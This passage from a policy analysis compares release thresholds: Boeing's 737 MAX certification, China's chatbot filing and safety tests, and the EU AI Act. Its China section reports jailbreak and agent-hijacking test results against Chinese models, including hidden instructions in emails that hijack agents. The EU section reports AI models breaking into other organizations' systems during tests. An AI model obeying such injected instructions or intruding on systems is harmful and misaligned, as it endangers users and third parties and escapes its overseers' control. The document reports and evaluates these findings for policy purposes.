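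Boeing had evidence that pilots could respond too slowly to MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

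In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Boeing's pilots tried the new version in a simulator and kept the "major" classification, but the company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. On the day of the redesign, Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign.

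### Boeing's employees as judges

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to make certification decisions on its behalf. According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees. The delegated employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had faced "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

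Some of the delegated employees noticed the problems that later caused the crashes. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues dismissed them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that these concerns never reached the FAA. At least four delegated employees also knew about the 10-second test and did not report it. The certification process therefore put people in a position to find the flaw, but it did not ensure that the FAA heard about it.

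Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft in that case. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." A Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA agreed. The FAA eventually approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

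Volkswagen avoided a threshold by making its cars behave differently during the official test. Boeing instead chose the category in which the FAA would judge MCAS, which determined how strict the test would be. An AI law could have the same weakness if it required strong safeguards only for models with dangerous capabilities and let developers decide whether their models had those capabilities. Some American bills would have outside evaluators make such judgments, although the developer would pay them.

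Investigators disagree about how far Boeing and the FAA broke the rules. The House staff describe concealment by Boeing and an FAA captured by the company it oversaw. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If the inspector general is right, enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough, because the FAA also needed access to Boeing's evidence and enough expertise to challenge the company's assumptions.

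### After the crashes

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had survived the same fault after a third pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told them which switches to use.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Before certification, Boeing had to show that nobody should expect even one crash of this kind. Once the aircraft was in service, the burden of proof moved from Boeing to the FAA, which let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing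 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

Boeing could not deliver the aircraft to customers as usual until it satisfied regulators, and the grounding lasted until November 2020. Early predictions were that a simple software fix would be enough, but the longer review uncovered further safety problems. The FAA (2022) conclusions on the aircraft's return to service list the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands from MCAS as the first two issues. Withholding permission therefore produced safety work, but only after two crashes had made the failure obvious.

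It also gave Boeing a reason to influence the tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that during the new review, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An assumption about that reaction time had allowed MCAS to pass the original certification.

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks and bans undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA. It also led the FAA to ask for clearer records of possible failures and pilots' response times. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes boards of technical specialists independent of the project who can examine a design early in certification.

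These changes address how MCAS passed certification, but it is harder to tell whether the FAA would notice a different problem. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General wrote in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that it was not clear that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk concerns among Boeing's delegated staff.

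Closer review also takes time. The FAA certified a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade (FAA, 2026). The agency performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot behavior, and required design changes where necessary.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing and has found a way to check part of it. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) reports that the two sets of findings were comparable, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates on its own again. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's evaluations with its own. But the FAA and Boeing were inspecting finished aircraft before delivery,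 and their comparable findings do not show that they would agree about how a pilot will react to a new kind of failure.

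## China's safety tests before a chatbot's public release

China already enforces a deployment threshold for chatbots, although it mostly tests whether a model produces content that Chinese law forbids. The developer tests its own model against published pass marks, and officials then try the model themselves before the public can use it. By contrast, Boeing did much of the testing for the 737 MAX's certification, and the FAA often relied on its results.

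### Who must file and who decides

China's central government set the rules in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the government if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, says officials read this phrase broadly enough to include all typical chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

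Under China's earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, filing was a notification that companies could submit up to ten working days after launch. Scholars disagree about whether filing for generative AI is different. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as registration, while Matt Sheehan says regulators run it more like a licensing regime, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024, and their accounts support Sheehan. Before release, a company gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains it and the officials test it again. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run these tests or only forward documents to the national office, which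 completes the filing.

A company needs only to register with its local office if its product simply calls a model that someone else has filed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of October 31, 2026. In August 2024, there were 190 filed models.

Nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and a company that fails can keep trying. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Euronews (2024) reported that one company told the Financial Times its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and can have foreign services blocked. Apple had to use a Chinese company's model for its AI features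 in China and chose Alibaba's, according to 9to5Mac (2025).

### The test

The pass marks first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), followed in November 2025 and kept the main figures. Both documents list the same 31 types of risk in five groups.

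| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
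| Failures in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 types of risk and updates them at least once a month. It then draws at least 1,000 at random and has people check the model's answers. It also runs an automated check on a sample of at least 1,000, using keywords and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's direct output, so a developer can't reach it by filtering out bad answers afterward.

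Another test covers refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups, and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. It then samples at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Without the 5 percent limit, a developer could pass by training its model to avoid politics.

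Here is how two invented models would fare with the smallest permitted samples.

| Check | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 985 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 915 | 970 |
| Forbidden questions refused | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | 300 |
| Legitimate questions refused | At most 15 of 300 | 12 | 27 |
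| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Model A passes even though people found 70 of its answers unacceptable. Model B hardly ever produces forbidden content, but it fails because it refuses 9 percent of the legitimate questions. Its developer has to teach it to distinguish legitimate questions from those it should refuse, which is harder than making it more cautious.

Because the pass marks apply to the average across all questions, a model can pass while failing a whole category. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that got all 25 wrong could still score 97.5 percent. In the refusal test, if a bank of 500 questions included the minimum of 20 on terrorism, the sample would contain about 12 of them, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96 percent of the questions. These marks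 are too loose for a danger where one bad answer could be disastrous. As with aircraft, even a perfect score on so small a sample could not show that such answers were rare enough.

### Who marks the test

The developer may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Almost every company does it in-house, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft of the national standard. These companies therefore write the questions and grade the answers themselves. The national standard suggests improving a model by training it on questions that lead it to produce risky content, and it has no rule that keeps those questions out of the final test. But TC260's document requires the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments to sign an in-house report, which makes them accountable for it.

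The published marks are also somewhat flexible. The national standard is recommended, not legally binding, and its refusal marks are in an appendix labeled "for reference." Under TC260's document, a company that misses a requirement can explain why and describe how it plans to comply, and officials decide whether that is good enough.

Regulators often want more than the minimum. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

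The officials' own tests are the main protection against a developer that trains its model just to pass. Nobody has published the questions the officials ask, so a company can't prepare for them exactly. The secrecy also hinders safety work, because a company that doesn't know why it failed can't direct that work at the problem.

### Filters, staff and coached chatbots

The standard requires work well beyond the test. A developer has to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy." After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The developer should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly. Once the service is running, the developer must screen what users type and employ enough staff to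 monitor a service of its size.

Companies have done at least some of this. Bit Wise describes a February 2024 white paper in which Alibaba explains how it controls content from training data to deployment, in steps that closely follow the official requirements. Chatbots usually close a conversation after refusing a forbidden question, which makes it harder for the user to rephrase it. Bit Wise says the largest companies probably have whole teams for content control, but gives no headcount. Outside agencies now also coach companies through the test, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarizes another Wall Street Journal report.

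It is less certain how much of the required work on training data companies do. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data sources are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also expresses doubt in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) about how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models.

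The behavior that officials test most heavily did change. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots refused or gave answers that matched the government's position, and the results were almost the same in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Developers made their models meet a demanding requirement, and the effect carried over to languages that censors care less about.

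### Weapons, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

None of the 31 types of risk is specifically about weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. TC260's 2024 document mentioned them in one sentence, which told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test for these, and the 2025 standard dropped the sentence. The standard tells companies to watch for malicious inputs, but the question tests don't require jailbreak attempts, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

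The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. When testers used publicly available jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other prohibited tasks in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to carry out.

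A newer DeepSeek model did no better against jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts across weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. One publicly available jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had not fixed a known weakness.

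Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had better results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it resisted custom-made attacks for longer than other openly published models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

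These comparisons are open to dispute. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. In the GLM-5.2 study, it tested the American models with all their developers' safeguards on, including separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. A Chinese company's public service must have filters too, and CAISI acknowledges that testing those services might have given different results. CAISI also has a stake in the outcome, because its work is part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

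The objection has limits because anyone can run an openly published model without filters, so CAISI's setup matches how an attacker might use one. Struppek and colleagues also warn that anyone with access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro through an online interface could exploit the old jailbreak. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, also reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

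Overall, Chinese developers' safety work has been most thorough where the test is most demanding. But the test's omissions can't fully explain the weaknesses elsewhere, because American developers made their models more resistant to jailbreaks without any legal threshold, and Z.ai made its model more resistant to hijacking when no Chinese test measured it. A legal threshold can reliably get developers to do the safety work it measures, while other safety work depends on a developer's reputation, customers and own concerns.

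### What falls outside the rules

The 2023 rules exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, use it internally for research, or sell it abroad without filing. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home.

Updates can also go without official review. According to ChinaTalk, the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share an entry. The national standard calls for companies to repeat their own assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define the word.

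Openly published models are the largest gap. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download and run it. AppInChina, a compliance firm, advises in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company in China probably needs a full filing if it runs or modifies such a model for the public. This makes the company answerable for its own service but doesn't cover a person who runs the model privately or in another country. TC260's 2024 document required services built on another company's model to use one that had been filed, and lawyers disagreed about whether this banned foreign models. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

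The openly published models have become more dangerous. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, scored 32 percent on a benchmark of building software exploits, compared with about 21 percent for GLM-5.2. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British government testers judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The leading American models got much further in the same simulation, but their developers can monitor users and cut them off. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Chinese officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk.

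### Moves toward frontier risks in 2026

Chinese authorities have started paying more attention to these dangers. The think tank that tested coding models had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, by September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, and TC260 had issued a third version of its AI safety framework. TC260 also made agents one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards, including one on security tests for agents. The report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, but some of its measures would limit how far an agent can act on its own.

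China may later set a stricter bar for the most capable models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see officials converging on a three-level system. Developers could publish models with basic capabilities freely, models with frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. The review would extend the rules to publishing a model, even if its developer offered no service to the Chinese public. Officials would have to weigh the review against the benefits of open release, which Cheung and Wang say helps China make up for having less computing power than the United States.

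Some developers have already become more cautious. Concordia AI reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Kimi's developer took steps to curb the model's use in cyberattacks, and that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a new safety department.

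## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves most decisions before release to the developer and lets regulators intervene afterward, whereas Chinese officials try out a chatbot before the public can use it. The Act sets one bar for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Catastrophic Liability* with a system that evaluates job candidates. The system is high-risk because of its use, while the model it is built on may pose a "systemic risk" because of its capabilities, even during training.

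The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

### The bar for high-risk uses

The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets seven requirements. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists them as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, clear information for users, human oversight, and accuracy combined with robustness and cybersecurity.

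The risk management requirement comes closest to stating a level of safety. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable." Before sale, it must also test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. The Act gives no figures for acceptable risk or for the test thresholds, so providers of similar systems can set different standards.

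The European Commission's *Article 43* determines who carries out the assessment.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems that do not fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | An outside body |
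| Medical devices and other products that already have their own safety laws | Whoever assesses the product under those laws |

National authorities approve the outside bodies, which are called notified bodies. These bodies examine the provider's technical documentation and its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the "digital omnibus," clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body. The Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring and the other listed uses, but it must consider whether enough qualified bodies exist.

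Technical standards are meant to make these general duties more specific. European standards organizations write them at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a provider following them meets the requirements they cover. Without a standard, a hiring company must decide for itself what counts as an acceptable risk or an appropriate test. For biometric systems, standards also determine whether the provider can avoid an outside assessment.

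### One hiring system

Suppose that in 2028, after the postponed rules take effect, a company wants to start selling software that ranks job applicants. It must first identify the risks. The software might rank women lower because it learned from an employer's past decisions, or employers might misuse it by rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. The company must remove these risks through better design where it can, add controls for those that remain, and tell employers how to use the software properly.

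Before testing, the company decides that, among equally qualified applicants, the share of men the software recommends for interview may exceed the share of women by at most 4 percentage points. The first test finds a gap of 6 points, so the company corrects its training data and tests again. The gap falls to 3 points, and the software passes. A competitor with the same initial gap but a limit of 8 points would have passed the first time and had no reason to correct anything.

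Article 9 also does not specify whether to use the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval, the choice that Raman and colleagues raised. If the software recommended 20 percent of 500 men and 17 percent of 500 women, the gap would be 3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 8. The software would pass on the average estimate but fail on the upper end.

The company then follows the self-assessment procedure in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which has three steps:

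1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the seven requirements.
3. It checks that the way it developed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation.

If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration and can start selling. No official has to approve the software or the 4-point limit. Boeing's employees also judged parts of their own company's aircraft, but on behalf of an agency that could refuse the certificate. Under the AI Act, national authorities can ask for the documentation later, and the company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software. Changes it planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so software that keeps learning can stay on sale.

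If the company built its software on another developer's model, the amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the software company needs to comply. This makes it harder for the model's developer to leave all the work to the specialist, the problem that Laufer and colleagues analyzed. But the Act only obliges the developer to help, and does not set a maximum level of hiring bias for the model itself.

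### The bar for the most capable models

The rules for general-purpose models use a coverage threshold based on computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's executive order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if it has similar capabilities or impact.

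Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with deliberate attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties cover dangers that China's question tests leave out. They also apply to models that anyone can download, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

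The Act does not define how much systemic risk is too much. The main guidance is a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in consultation with companies and others. The EU published it in July 2025. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its model, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer therefore both sets the deployment threshold and decides whether its model meets it.

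Suppose two developers each find that their model raises novices' success rate on a dangerous biological task by 15 percentage points. One has set its limit at 10 points and the other at 20. The first must improve its safeguards before release, while the second can release immediately, and both have followed their own criteria. A developer that expects a result of 15 has a commercial reason to choose the higher limit.

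The Code still goes further than a purely private policy because a regulator can question the developer's choices. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers do not have to disclose that they made these choices, including what to count as safe and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would make them easier to compare without telling developers what to decide.

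*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Unlike an official technical standard, the Code creates no presumption that a developer has met its legal duties, so signing it does not guarantee compliance.

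### What the Commission can do

A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In practice, the burden of proof shifts toward the regulator once the model is on sale, as it did for the 737 MAX.

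Fines for model developers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. If it would earn €5 billion by releasing an unsafe model, the fine alone would not be enough to deter it, even if it were certain to pay. Having to withdraw the model from the European market could cost the developer more than the fine, though it could still sell the model elsewhere.

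These powers also depend on having enough experts. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, fewer than the 47 in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

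### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The office enclosed guidance on how outside evaluators should examine a model.

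Another set of requests went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Virkkunen put their number at about 20, and Mondaq at more than 30. The duty to publish had applied for a year, but the Commission could not fine anyone during that time. Some of the companies may have had more time to comply, because the Act gives a transition period for models already on the market when the duty began. Even so, the number of missing summaries suggests that many developers neglected even a fairly simple legal duty when there was no penalty for doing so.

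In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked about safety. Models from both had broken into other organizations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Serban and colleagues note that the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrower reading is right, the Act's duties begin too late to prevent this kind of harm.

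Virkkunen has also suggested a simpler bar than the Code's. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If this were a rule, it would penalize candor, because a developer could comply by calling its model safe.

A request for information is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law. But it can lead to an evaluation, and developers now have to explain their safety practices to an authority that can fine them for misleading answers. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, quoted by Soares, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

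### Postponing the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus in November 2025. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
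| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules and approve outside bodies. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the central contact for enforcement. The deadline was August 2025. The amending law says that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

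Supporters also said the change would make Europe more competitive. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and that the US government had raised concerns. Virkkunen denied that the EU was backing down and said the delay would ensure that the standards and guidelines were ready first.

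Lobbying may have made the delay easier to pass, but European companies did have a practical problem, because they were still waiting for the standards that would specify how to comply. When Congress delayed the American exhaust limits, carmakers already knew what their cars had to achieve. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* cites the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who considered a postponement inevitable because companies could hardly have met the original date.

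Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing them. People who support the requirements have a different reason to object, because the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

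A company that sells even one copy of a high-risk system before the new start date can keep selling that type of system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. The hiring company in the example could avoid the assessment by launching in November 2027. It would then have a reason to put off any later redesign, including one that made the software fairer.

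### Companies that prepared early

A company that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline keeps its documentation and test results, which may help it win cautious customers. But it paid for them at least 16 months earlier than the law turned out to require, while competitors that waited could spend their money on new features. Carmakers that had invested in electric cars complained of a similar disadvantage when the EU relaxed its emission limits in 2025.

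Each postponement also gives companies a reason to think the next deadline is less likely to hold. As with the exhaust limits, preparing pays only if the rule is likely enough to take effect on time. If preparing costs €40,000 and being unprepared would cost €200,000 in lost sales, the chance of that has to be above 20 percent. At a cost of €40,000, most companies with a substantial product should still prepare, but one with small European sales might wait.

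The €40,000 cost is near the top of the official range. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission expects certain high-risk systems to cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 each. A €40,000 cost would be 2 percent of annual sales for a hiring product that earns €2 million a year, but 40 percent for one that earns €100,000. The omnibus lets smaller companies submit simpler documentation. The Commission's figures are forecasts rather than actual spending, and they do not show how much of the money would pay for safer systems instead of paperwork.

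*EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* (Mills, 2026) cites a survey, reported by Vision Compliance in April 2026, in which 78 percent of organizations had not taken meaningful steps toward compliance. The article wrongly says that the high-risk rules took effect that August, so its account should be read with caution. The Commission had proposed a delay five months before the report, and companies that expected it to pass had good reason to wait. The survey does not separate these companies from those that ignored the law.

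### Separating the Act from other European laws

The Act's effect on frontier developers' safety policies is hard to isolate. In 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, Anthropic already had a policy for testing models and holding them back. The Act could still change such policies by making developers justify them to a regulator, or lead companies without a policy to write one. Crediting the Act with a change would require evidence that a developer added a test or safeguard because of a European requirement, rather than its own plans or an American law.

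The best-known delays of AI launches in Europe are poor evidence that the AI Act's safety requirements keep products out. The delays had other causes, and the companies announced them before the Act took effect. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU in 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In June 2024, Meta put off its AI assistant after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features that month and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. All three products later reached Europe.

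The same applies to some of the EU's best-known enforcement. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed how it displays search results. When X's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people, the Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Google's response suggests that European penalties can change a large company's product, but officials can check compliance with the Digital Markets Act's conduct rules by looking at the product. Under the AI Act, they would first have to show that a developer had misjudged which risks were acceptable.

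## Anthropic's releases in 2026, limited by the company and then by the government

No federal law in the United States set a safety threshold for releasing AI models in 2026, so the leading developers worked under their own policies. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause from its policy in February. In April it withheld a model that the policy would have allowed it to release. In June the government forced it to take two models offline but did not publish any standard that the models had failed.

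### How company safety frameworks work

A company safety framework is a developer's policy for handling catastrophic risks. It usually sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, and safeguards for each one. In the strictest frameworks, the developer also promises not to release a model, or not to train a stronger one, until the safeguards are in place.

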